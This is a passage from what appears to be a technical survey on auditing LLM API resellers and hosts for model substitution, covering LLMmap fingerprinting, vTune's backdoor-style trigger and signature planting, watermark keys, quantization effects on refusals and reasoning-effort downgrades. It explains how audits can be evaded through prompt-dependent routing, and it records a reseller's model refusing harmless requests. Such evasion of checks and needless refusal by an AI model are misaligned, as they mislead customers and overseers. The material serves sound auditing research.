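Hidden instructions and filters mostly make honest services fail. When a provider chooses the model according to the prompt, a dishonest service can pass. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the provider sends prompt $x$ to another model. If $a(x)$ is the share of that prompt in the audit and $u(x)$ its share in customers' ordinary use, the overall substitution rates are

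$$q_{\text{audit}} = \sum_x a(x)\,q(x), \qquad q_{\text{users}} = \sum_x u(x)\,q(x)$$

The audit can estimate only $q_{\text{audit}}$. The two rates are certain to agree only if $q(x)$ is the same for every prompt or the auditor and the customers send the same mix of prompts.

Suppose a reseller sends programming questions, which make up 40% of customers' prompts, to a cheaper model and everything else to the claimed one. An auditor who asks only for random numbers and colours will measure a substitution rate of zero, even though the rate for customers is 40%.

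Drawing test prompts from ordinary use helps the auditor obtain substituted replies. If the provider substitutes on 5% of customers' prompts, a random sample of 100 such prompts includes at least one substituted reply with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. The auditor then has to distinguish any substituted replies from the genuine ones, which is hard to do from a single text.

Even a representative set of prompts may not be enough, because routing may also depend on the account, the load and the time of the request. Fang and colleagues allow for this and warn that their estimate of the substitution rate may then not hold for the service's overall traffic. Miao and colleagues likewise write that the practical scope of their audit depends on whether the audited requests represent ordinary service.

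LLMmap's formal model excludes some of these cases because Pasquini and colleagues assume that one query never affects the reply to the next. Routing based on past requests breaks that assumption. Anthropic's disclosed fallback also breaks it when the auditor asks several questions in one conversation.

Planted keys have the same limit. The secret reply shows which model answered the secret prompt, but other customers' prompts may go elsewhere.

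### Owners and customers who have control

Some parties who want to check a service control part of the process. A model owner checking a hosting company has chosen the weights, holds the secret key and can run the original model for comparison. A company that finetunes its own model and runs it on another company's computers is in the same position. If the owner puts a different key in each host's copy, as in leak tracing, the owner can also find out which host's copy is answering a reseller's customers.

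But the owner doesn't control the host's decoding software, and has no more control over the path of its prompts than any other customer.

A customer who pays a company to finetune a model controls the training data. Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring*, use this to check that the company did the work. A dishonest company might return the original model, change its weights at random or train on only part of the data. With their method, vTune, the customer plants a key through the dataset:

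1. The customer shows some of the dataset to a strong model, which writes a prompt for generating unpredictable text related to the data.
2. A second model uses this prompt to write a trigger phrase and a signature phrase.
3. The customer copies a few examples, adds the trigger to the end of each prompt and the signature to the start of each reply, and shuffles the copies into the dataset.
4. After the finetuning, the customer sends the marked prompts to the new model and counts the replies that contain the signature.

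In the main experiments, the company passed if at least 10% of the marked prompts produced the signature. Zhang and colleagues finetuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on seven datasets, which had 7,200 to 87,400 examples each and covered subjects such as recipes, mathematics and medicine. They aimed to add marked examples equal to 0.5% of each dataset, but they list 470 marked examples for one dataset of 15,000, which is about 3%.

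In 11 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset, at least 88% of the marked prompts produced the signature. The other three rates were 60% for Llama on programming data, and 61% for Gemma and 36% for Llama on summaries of Japanese news. Ten queries were enough to detect the signature in every setting. The estimated probability that a model without the training would pass the test was between about $10^{-45}$ and $10^{-33}$. Benchmark scores stayed about the same as after ordinary finetuning.

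The researchers also tested OpenAI's finetuning service with GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 1,500 examples from each of two datasets. Every marked prompt produced the signature, so they concluded that OpenAI was performing the finetuning as stated.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The tiny probabilities rule out a model that never saw the data, but not one that saw part of it. With 50 marked examples in a dataset of 10,000, the 10% rule requires only five signatures. A company that trained on a random tenth of the data would include at least five marked examples about 57% of the time, and would then probably pass the test.

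A stricter rule may not solve this. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the customer required the signature on half of the 50 marked examples, the company would need about 35% of the data to have a 1% chance of passing. They assume that the model responds only to marked examples it has seen. But all the examples share one trigger and one signature, and in another of their experiments a model learned the signature from five examples. Such a model would probably respond to the other 45 as well. The customer could instead mark fewer examples, so that a partial dataset is more likely to miss them.

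The signature also doesn't identify the model. Gemma 2B and GPT-4o mini both learned signatures this way, so a company could finetune a cheaper model than the one the customer chose and still pass the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vTune cannot verify the number of training rounds or distinguish full finetuning from LoRA.

More complete checks need the company's help. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing private data. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 15 minutes per training step for a model with about 10 million parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that such proofs are now feasible for forms of finetuning that change few parameters, such as LoRA. Its proofs cover the starting model and the training procedure as well as the dataset, but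 only the company can produce them.

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) proposes a way for users to check whether a service has deleted their data. They put private marks in the data before giving it to the service. After requesting deletion, they test whether the service's model still responds to the marks. A strong response suggests that the service kept using the data.

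### Entrusting keys to an auditor

An owner can also give its secret prompts or watermark key to an outside auditor, who can then test a hosting company's model without access to the weights. Customers have to trust what the owner says about which models contain the mark, and trust the auditor to keep the key from the host. Sharing the key is risky for the owner, because the key that detects a green-list watermark can also be used to forge one.

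In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues worry that a third party storing such secrets could leak them. Someone who obtained an owner's private adapter could find the secret prompts by trying many combinations of embeddings, though this would take a lot of computation. They suggest that voluntary commitments, regulation or law could support trust in the third party.

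Testing can expose the secret even if nobody leaks it. *Fingerprinting Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) proposes a zero-knowledge proof that would let anyone verify the mark repeatedly. When the test runs through an API, such a proof could hide the key from the public, but the provider would still receive every prompt the auditor sends.

Entrusting keys to a third party helps least when the owner runs the service. In the scheme by Xiong and colleagues, the registration authority has to give the owner the test texts and the secret encoder for the finetuning, and the owner could use them to finetune a second model. To prevent this, an auditor would have to supervise the training and follow the weights to the machines that serve them. An auditor with that much access would not need a planted key, because they could identify the weights directly, for instance through attestation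 (a signed statement from secure hardware about what is running).

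## A worked audit of resold model access

In late 2025, a team of security researchers used LLMmap to audit services that scientists were paying for. LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to eight fixed questions. The team published the audit in March 2026 and later revised it.

The services were unofficial resellers. People use them because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not sell access to their models in every country, or because they can't use the accepted payment methods or want a lower price. The auditors found 17 resellers used in 187 academic papers, and those papers had more than 5,900 citations by December 2025. At 15 of the 17, payments went to an individual rather than a company, and only one had a verifiable registration under China's licensing scheme for websites. Four had closed by the time the auditors wrote up their results.

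### Three resellers, eight models

The auditors studied three of the resellers closely and called them A, E and H. All three were among the most used, stayed online throughout the study, and sold models from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek families. Individuals ran A and E, and a registered company ran H. E bought from more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its offers as reverse-engineered or reduced in quality. The auditors chose only offers that E labelled as coming from the official source.

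They tested the same eight models at each of the three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. The failure rate describes only these three resellers, because the endpoints are not a random sample of the market and the eight at each reseller share an operator and probably some software.

LLMmap's published database covered 42 models and was too old for this audit. The auditors added 18, including all eight models under test, whose answers they collected from the official services. They also added open-weight models that a reseller might use as cheap substitutes, such as Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B-Chat, a 9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

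The auditors then sent LLMmap's questions to every endpoint and to the official services, and recorded which model had the nearest stored signature and the distance to it. An endpoint failed if the nearest model was not the advertised one. If the models matched, the auditors still flagged the endpoint when its distance was more than 1.25 times that of the official service.

### Eleven wrong names

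LLMmap returned a different model for 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 46%. Three more had the right name but lay unusually far from the official service. Each cell below gives the nearest model and the distance to it:

| Sold as | Official service | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | correct, 20.0 | GPT-4o, 16.7 | correct, 19.2 | Qwen2.5-7B, 17.4 |
| GPT-5 | correct, 13.1 | GLM-4-9B-Chat, 20.9 | GLM-4-9B-Chat, 23.5 | correct, 16.2 |
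| GPT-5-mini | correct, 14.6 | correct but far, 18.6 | correct, 16.0 | GPT-5, 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | correct, 17.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 17.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14.1 | correct, 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | correct, 15.2 | correct but far, 19.8 | correct, 15.4 | correct, 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | correct, 18.0 | correct, 18.0 | correct, 17.4 | correct, 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | correct, 11.8 | DeepSeek-V3-0324, 19.8 | correct but far, 21.3 | Gemma 2 9B, 23.4 |
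| DeepSeek-Reasoner | correct, 17.0 | DeepSeek-Chat, 19.0 | correct, 21.2 | DeepSeek-Chat, 22.7 |

The limit of 1.25 is a judgement call. At 1.2, the auditors would also have flagged GPT-5 at H and DeepSeek-Reasoner at E.

Four of the 11 wrong names come from a different family than the advertised model: GLM-4-9B-Chat twice, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. The other seven are relatives of the advertised model. They are weaker evidence that the service differs from the official one, because LLMmap's mistakes in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues were mostly between related models.

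Prices also give reason to doubt that a substitution took place in some of the seven cases. In four of them, LLMmap named a model that its owner sells for more than the advertised one. Reseller H, for example, would have been answering requests for GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, which costs five times as much at official prices. E charged $0.29 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Google charged $2.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model LLMmap named. A reseller with unusually cheap access might still do this, but it seems more likely that LLMmap confused related models. A's case is less clear because it charged $2.90 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is seven times the official price and enough to cover the newer model.

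The most convincing of the seven is DeepSeek-Reasoner at A. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are thinking and non-thinking modes with the same official price per token. A reseller that turns thinking off saves money because the model writes fewer tokens. A's endpoint resembled DeepSeek-Chat and did much worse than the official service on competition mathematics, as a model without thinking would.

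The auditors also ran Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two services' replies come from the same distribution. In their summary, ten of the 11 endpoints with wrong names also failed this test. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash at E, the match that made the least commercial sense. This supports the view that the other ten differed from the official services, but it doesn't show which models they were running.

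### How often a flag is right

To measure LLMmap's error rates, the auditors set up honest and deceptive endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest endpoints and missed 5% of the deceptive ones.

The chance that a flagged service is really substituting also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 services substitute. LLMmap flags 95 of them, along with 27 of the 900 honest services, so 95 of the 122 flags are right, or about 78%. If $s$ is the share of services that substitute, the general formula is

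$$P(\text{substituted} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.95\,s}{0.95\,s + 0.03\,(1 - s)}$$

With $s = 0.45$, close to the share of endpoints that failed in this audit, about 96% of flags are right.

This assumes that the error rates from the controlled test carry over to real resellers. They may not, because a reseller can add hidden instructions or settings that the auditors' own endpoints did not have. In the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, which varied both, LLMmap's error rate was 9% for models in its training data and 19% for models added later. The table shows how much this matters, keeping the miss rate at 5%:

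| False alarm rate | Flags that are right if 10% substitute | Flags that are right if 45% substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78% | 96% |
| 9% | 54% | 90% |
| 19% | 36% | 80% |

LLMmap correctly identified all eight official services. With so few tests, this result rules out only a false alarm rate above 31%, at 95% confidence.

Even with a 19% error rate, an audit of 24 honest endpoints would produce 11 or more wrong names in only about 1 in 400 cases, if the errors were independent. Some of these endpoints therefore almost certainly behaved differently from the official services, but it is less certain which ones did and why.

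### GPT-5 or a small model

The GPT-5 endpoints at A and E both matched GLM-4-9B-Chat. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, they scored only 2.2 and 7.8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. The contest has 30 questions and the auditors ran each test three times, so the gaps are two and seven answers out of 90.

GLM-4-9B-Chat should have done far worse. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports that it solved 50.6% of the problems in MATH, an easier set of competition questions. It scored 28.8% on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions on which guessing would give 25%.

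The auditors acknowledge that the gap is much smaller than they would expect from a 9-billion-parameter substitute. They suggest that a substitute may keep up with the claimed model on standard tasks and fall behind only on questions that need hard reasoning or strictly correct answers. But AIME questions need both, so this explanation does not work well here.

A likelier explanation is that the true model was missing from the database. LLMmap always returns the nearest entry, however poor the match. Zhipu's newer and much stronger GLM-4.5 was not among the 60 models. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that it scored 91.0% on the 2024 contest, slightly above OpenAI's o3. If A and E were serving GLM-4.5 or a similar model, its older relative would be a likely nearest match. Many other candidates were missing too. The database included only eight of the 20 most used models on OpenRouter in November 2025,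 according to a ranking the auditors reproduce.

The distances fit this explanation but do not prove it. The two endpoints were 20.9 and 23.5 from GLM-4-9B-Chat's stored signature, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own. But some models are always far from their stored signatures, and the official GPT-4o-mini was 20.0 from its own. When Pasquini and colleagues tried to recognise unlisted models, a single distance limit "proved unreliable" because typical distances varied from model to model. Their classifier therefore uses six statistics of a service's distances to all the stored signatures, including the mean, minimum and variance. An auditor could run it before accepting a surprising match, although it is far from perfect.

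The endpoints may also have used GPT-5 for some requests. At E, the standard deviation of the token counts on AIME was 3,920, close to the official service's 4,065. Such variation is typical of a model that thinks at length about hard problems, which GLM-4-9B-Chat does not do. E may have sent mathematics to GPT-5 and LLMmap's short questions to another model, or used GPT-5 throughout with instructions that changed its answers. At A, the standard deviation was only 1,312, so its results may have a different explanation. Token counts are weak evidence because the reseller reports them.

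Anyone could settle part of this by running GLM-4-9B-Chat, whose weights are public, on the same 30 questions. If it solved only a few, it could not have produced the answers that A and E returned.

### The right name and the wrong answers

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, because LLMmap named it correctly at all three resellers but the resellers' answers were far less accurate than the official service's. At reseller E, even the LLMmap distance was almost the same as the official service's. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, the official service answered 83.8% correctly and the resellers between 36.6% and 37.3%. On 571 legal questions, the official service scored 77.2% and the resellers between 34.5% and 37.1%.

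The auditors suggest that the resellers saved money by serving the real model with its thinking turned off or sharply reduced, but their own data cast doubt on this. The official DeepSeek-Chat, which also answers without thinking, got 73% of the medical questions right, so a lack of thinking seems insufficient to explain a score of 37%. Turning off thinking should also make reply lengths more uniform. On AIME, the standard deviation of token counts at the official DeepSeek service was 3,036 with thinking and 308 without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 8,175 at the official service and between 6,124 and 16,489 at the resellers, which suggests that the model was still thinking, at least on mathematics questions.

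Hidden instructions may also lower scores. In an early trial in *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus gave 6 correct answers out of 40 when the prompt included an instruction about refusing, and 20 after the researchers removed it, although they did not isolate the instruction as the cause. The auditors mention altered prompts as a possible cause of low scores, along with wrong settings and text cut off for length.

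Three separate resellers lost almost exactly the same number of points on one model, while GPT-5-mini lost only a few points at any of them. That similarity suggests a shared cause, such as a common supplier. Alternatively, the auditors' software may have failed to read this model's answers in the format the resellers returned. Wu and colleagues guard against this by excluding unreadable replies from the score instead of counting them as wrong.

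LLMmap's eight questions could not reveal the cause, whatever it was. A medical researcher who relied on LLMmap's result here would have used a service that got most answers wrong.

### What the auditors claim

The auditors combined four kinds of evidence for each endpoint: LLMmap's result, Model Equality Testing, accuracy, and how much response times varied. They rated an endpoint as high risk if it failed at least three. Eleven endpoints were high risk, nine medium and four low. The high-risk group differs from the 11 endpoints with wrong names because it includes Gemini 2.5 Flash at A and H and excludes two endpoints with wrong names, which were rated medium risk.

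The auditors acknowledge that tests from outside cannot show whether a substitute is a finetuned, quantized or distilled model or another version, and may not reveal a quietly altered prompt. A good enough imitation could pass both LLMmap and Model Equality Testing, so a pass means only that the auditors found no sign of substitution. Owners may also change their official models without notice, which would change the reference used for comparison.

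Given these limits, the auditors go too far when they write that the evidence "establishes a deceptive model claim" if a service sells one model and its signature matches another. A match alone can't distinguish deception from a hidden prompt or an error by LLMmap. The signatures of the GPT-5 endpoints, for example, matched a model that almost certainly did not produce all their answers. The auditors' more cautious wording elsewhere, that the matches are consistent with substitution, is better supported.

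The auditors also conclude that a higher price doesn't indicate a more faithful service. They fitted a regression that predicted the loss of accuracy from price, LLMmap's distance, whether the name was wrong, and whether the model was a reasoning model. Neither price nor a wrong name had a detectable effect. The estimated effect of a wrong name was 0.2 percentage points, but with a standard error of 7.3, which is compatible with a loss of 15 points. When the auditors left out the three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints, a wrong name was associated with a loss of 7.7 points. Twenty-four endpoints are too few to conclude much about either factor.

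### Newer models and a second visit

Wu and colleagues carried out a similar audit a year later, with 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official service answered correctly and several cheaper models missed, asked each question five times, and compared the scores. They did not try to name the substitute.

The researchers flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this audit doesn't prove a link between price and quality either. Six services stood out both in the first test and when the researchers retested them 11 to 18 days later.

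For others, the verdict changed between visits. Of the 35 combinations of reseller and model that the researchers tested twice, nine were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. One reseller's version of GPT-6 Astra matched the official score on the first visit but scored 25 percentage points lower on the second, when some of its answers described the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature as a future event. That would fit a reseller sending some requests to an older model. But the researchers never compared the official service with itself in the same way, so they do not know how many verdicts would change by chance.

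Some flags had explanations other than a cheaper model. One reseller was flagged on the second visit only because its Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, compared with one refusal at the official service. Another seemed to add instructions for a coding assistant to every request and reported about 59,500 more input tokens than the official service for the same question.

A single audit can therefore go out of date within weeks. The auditors of A, E and H recommend mixing a few LLMmap questions into ordinary use every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw replies so others can check them later.

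## What a passed check can miss

LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at three resellers whose services answered most medical questions wrong. A correct identification can therefore miss an important change in the service.

Quantization can cause the same problem. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits but only 30.7% at 4 bits. If a host advertises the 16-bit model but serves the 4-bit copy, its customers get a model that answers about 66 more of every 1,000 harmful medical requests. An owner's test should recognise the copy, but an auditor's test should fail the host, so the two aims that Zhu and colleagues call opposite require different results here.

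Auditors could require a higher score than owners do, but that works only if altered copies reliably score lower than unaltered ones, and quantized copies often don't.

### Text and benchmark scores after quantization

The classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to recognise 8-bit copies by their writing did no better than chance. The tests covered four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two kinds of 8-bit copy and four kinds of classifier. Each classifier learned from 10,000 replies per version and then sorted 1,000 new ones from each. All 32 accuracies were within 1.7 percentage points of 50%, and guessing on 2,000 replies has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, Sun and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one series with about 80%.

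*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) extends the result to 4 bits. Text alone did not distinguish 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of a model, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations distinguished them almost every time, from the first quantized layer onwards. An ordinary text API doesn't return those activations. Tests that pool many replies can still detect some 4-bit copies from text, as the next section explains.

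Quantizing models to 8 bits also barely changed their benchmark scores. Cai and colleagues tested five models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and no score changed by more than half a percentage point. The largest drop, from 62.76% to 62.30% for Llama 3 8B, is less than twice the standard deviation expected for the difference between single runs of the two versions.

The same model fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on competition mathematics, but the lower figure may come from a single run. The paper lists a spread of exactly zero for the 8-bit copy, which is implausible for four independent runs at a temperature of 0.5. On graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 3.7 points higher than the original.

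### Refusals can change when accuracy doesn't

A copy that writes and scores like the original may still deserve to fail, because accuracy is a poor guide to safety. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7% of its accuracy on a medical exam, the smallest loss of any model in the study, but it also lost 18% of its refusals. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refused slightly more often at 4 bits.

How much a model's refusals change depends heavily on how the host compresses, or quantizes, its weights. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) summarises tests in which the refusal rates of some compressed copies changed by up to 57 percentage points, while those of copies in one common 4-bit format changed by no more than 3. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization sometimes strengthens refusals.

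Other safety properties can change separately. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), quantization to 4 bits made a model more likely to comply with deceptive prompts, and this did not track changes in its refusals or instruction following. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget.

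A model's refusal rate can stay nearly the same while the requests it refuses change. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), researchers left the weights unchanged but lowered the precision of the cache, where the model stores intermediate results for the text so far. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests fell from 51.9% to 49.7%, a net loss of seven refusals. But the model answered 22 of the 166 requests it had previously refused, so it must have refused 15 that it had previously answered. With the same change, Gemma 2 9B answered only one of the 233 requests it had previously refused.

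If a fingerprint gives the same verdict on a 16-bit model and its 4-bit copy, a pass doesn't establish which one a service runs, so it doesn't justify applying an evaluator's safety findings to that service.

### Fingerprints on altered models

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of fingerprinting, introduces LEAFBENCH, a benchmark for comparing methods on altered models. It contains 149 models and configurations derived from seven base models. Some have altered weights, while others differ only in system prompt, sampling settings or added documents. For each of 13 source models, a fingerprinting method must identify which of the 149 descend from it.

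The table shows each method's AUC, which is the probability that a random descendant resembles the source more than a random unrelated model does. Guessing gives 0.5. LLMmap, TRAP and Model Equality Testing use only the model's replies, while HuRef uses its weights.

| Change to the model | LLMmap | TRAP | Model Equality Testing | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General finetuning | 0.535 | 0.619 | 0.505 | 0.984 |
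| Finetuning of few parameters, as in LoRA | 0.566 | 0.661 | 0.509 | 1.000 |
| Quantization | 0.551 | 0.743 | 0.589 | 1.000 |
| Merging with other models | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.568 | 0.985 |
| Distillation | 0.515 | 0.567 | 0.561 | 1.000 |
| General-purpose system prompt | 0.650 | 0.728 | 0.659 | weights unchanged |

An owner who can download the suspect model can tell almost perfectly from its weights whether it descends from their own. But when Shao and colleagues allowed false matches for 1% of unrelated models, the four methods that use only replies recognised just 23% to 36% of descendants.

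Accuracy alone overstates how well these methods work. LLMmap classified 84% of the pairs correctly, but most pairs are unrelated. If the seven families were equal in size, a program that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time.

The low scores, including the 0.551 for LLMmap on quantized models, probably arise partly because the benchmark often tests whether a chat model descends from a base model not trained to chat, and the two answer questions very differently. TRAP's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.71 when the source was a base model, and between 0.78 and 0.89 when it was a chat model. The 0.551 is therefore not good evidence that LLMmap is sensitive to quantization.

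LEAFBENCH tests whether a fingerprint can show an owner that a model was derived from theirs, so even a perfect score doesn't help an auditor much. HuRef's score of 1.000 on quantized copies means that every copy looked more like its source than any unrelated model did, so an owner's threshold would accept them all. An auditor needs to know how often unaltered copies pass and altered ones fail, which the benchmark does not measure. It also doesn't test planted keys, but *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) adds to the evidence that these survive quantization.

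### Finding the claimed model and finding only that model

Mixed routing creates a further gap between the two aims. Suppose a provider sends a random tenth of its requests to the claimed model, which always gives the secret reply to a planted key, and the rest to a model that never does. The probability that an auditor sees the secret reply at least once in $n$ queries is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

This reaches 99% at 44 queries. The auditor will almost certainly find the claimed model, although nine tenths of the traffic goes elsewhere.

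Ownership tests often require only a few matches, because an owner needs to find only one unlicensed copy. Russinovich and colleagues accept two matches out of ten. If every key works on the fingerprinted model, a service that diverts a random half of its requests to another model would pass their test 98.9% of the time.

An auditor who wants to show that the service runs only the claimed model has to count the misses. If all $n$ replies match and the substitute never gives the secret reply, the largest diverted share still plausible at 95% confidence is

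$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 44 matches out of 44, the auditor can rule out a diverted share above 6.6%. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor needs 299 matches without a miss. Even the right model sometimes misses a real key, so the auditor should first measure how often a trusted copy misses, then fail a service only if it misses significantly more often. The limit applies only to prompts that the provider routes the same way as the test prompts.

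Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, apply the same idea without planting anything. Their method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings, which different models produce with different biases. It then counts the replies that would be unusual for the claimed model. Let $a$ be the share of unusual replies from the claimed model, $u$ the share from the substitute and $f$ the share from the service. The estimated diverted share is

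$$\hat{q} = \frac{f - a}{u - a}$$

If $a$ is 2%, $u$ is 62% and the service gives 8% unusual replies, the estimate is 10%.

The number of queries needed depends mainly on $a$. To see at least one unusual reply from the substitute with probability $1 - \delta$, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q\,u}$$

queries, or 49 in this example for a probability of 95%. But an honest service would also produce at least one unusual reply in 49 queries about 63% of the time. The auditor therefore has to require several unusual replies, which takes more queries. When the claimed model almost never gives unusual replies, halving the diverted share roughly doubles the number of queries. When the two models' replies overlap heavily, it quadruples it.

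Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on pairs drawn from 17 commercial and open-weight models. For the typical pair, it needed about 64 queries to separate honest from mixed services at a diverted share of 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. These are the queries needed to reach an AUC of 0.95, which measures how well IRIS ranks mixed services above honest ones, so a test with a fixed false alarm rate may need more. With 80 queries, their full test detected a diverted share of 30% in 85% of trials, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That result covers only the 218 of 272 pairs that were different enough to test. The other 54 include close relatives, which are among the most plausible substitutes.

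### Hidden instructions and reduced reasoning

A service can send every request to the right weights and still behave differently. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. It also cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. A planted key that kept working through such an incident would confirm the model's origin without revealing the problem.

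A relay can also change the reasoning effort setting. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning to pay for, and the higher settings can use several times as many tokens. If the relay lowers the setting, the same model still answers, so a fingerprint that identifies the model can still match.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin leave reasoning effort out of IRIS because a relay that bills by the token gains nothing by reducing it. Zhang, Zhang and Liu objected in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (November 2026) that some relays charge by request or subscription, and that a relay can falsify the token counts it reports.

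The SWAP method sends the relay the same problem twice in random order, once at the paid setting and once at a low one, and a program scores both answers. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to score higher. The null hypothesis is that the relay is cheating, and the relay passes only if the answer from the paid setting scores higher often enough to reject that hypothesis.

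To measure the evidence, SWAP imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fraction $b$ of it on the paid answer each time. After $s$ wins and $l$ losses, the average wealth over all fractions from 0 to 1 is

$$E = \int_0^1 (1+b)^s (1-b)^l \, db$$

If the relay cheats, the probability that $E$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can check $E$ after every pair and stop once it reaches 20. Seven wins in a row give an $E$ of about 32, but six give only 18. The paper lists some passes after six pairs, which this formula does not allow.

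The researchers could audit 20 of the 27 models they tried. Most of the others, including GPT-6 Astra, solved the problems about as well at low effort as at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 showed a difference only on problems so long that one audit would cost over $10. On a relay the researchers built, every honest service passed, but so did 3.7% of those with reduced effort.

SWAP audited seven commercial relays 89 times in total. Six relays failed at least one audit, and there were 20 failures in all. SWAP classed nine of the failures as downgrades and 11 as upgrades, in which the relay seemed to run low-effort requests at a higher effort setting. An upgrade can cost the customer money if the relay bills by the token.

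Some cases were clear. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, an honest service scored 94% at the paid setting and 6% at the low one. One relay scored 7% and 5% at those settings, so its paying customers apparently got little or no reasoning. Another relay scored 100% and 93%.

Other failures are doubtful. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the honest scores were 95% and 67%. One relay failed with 90% and 72%, and another with 90% and 70%. The two relays' scores were almost identical, but SWAP classed the first as an upgrade and the second as a downgrade. The 5% guarantee limits how often a cheating relay passes, but not how often an honest one fails or gets the wrong label.

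A pass shows only that the relay treated the paid request better than the low-effort one. It doesn't identify the model, so a relay could pass by running a cheaper model and applying its effort settings.

### Tests that react to any change

Chauvin and colleagues designed a test to notice even tiny changes. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely first word of the reply. If $d$ is the difference between the two tokens' scores and $T$ is the temperature, the model picks the first token over the second with probability

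$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

At an exact tie, $p$ is 50%. Suppose a small change to the weights raises $d$ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises only to 50.25%, but at a temperature of 0.001 it rises above 99.99%. A change too small to noticeably affect ordinary replies can therefore make one of the two answers almost never appear.

LLMPrint also relies on near-ties, but for the opposite purpose of recognising altered copies.

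B3IT, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps the prompts whose answers vary. It records 50 answers to each of these as a baseline. Later checks collect three answers to each of five prompts. In tests on nine open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.87 in distinguishing unaltered models from copies finetuned for a single training step.

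The researchers also monitored 53 live services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had begun redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

B3IT compares a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, so it cannot show that the service was running the claimed model at the start. It also doesn't identify what changed. It works best at a temperature near zero, which some newer services don't let users set.

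High sensitivity has other drawbacks. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that more sensitive test queries for image classifiers were easier to tell from ordinary ones.

A very sensitive test also detects differences unrelated to cheating. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services, with settings that always select the most likely token, and compared the replies with those of their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The replies never matched exactly. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare companies that host the same open-weight model. It could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts, which the researchers attribute to real differences in quantization and software.

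If an auditor failed hosts for any difference, nearly every host would fail. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which changes the provider's claim allows, and measure how much unaltered copies of the model differ under those changes. For example, a claim might allow different hardware but not lower precision.

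## Checks that need nothing planted

An auditor who can't plant a key or a watermark can still compare a service's ordinary replies with those of a reference model. Some comparisons need only a trusted endpoint, while others need the reference model's weights. A few checks depend on information only the provider can supply.

### Comparing whole replies

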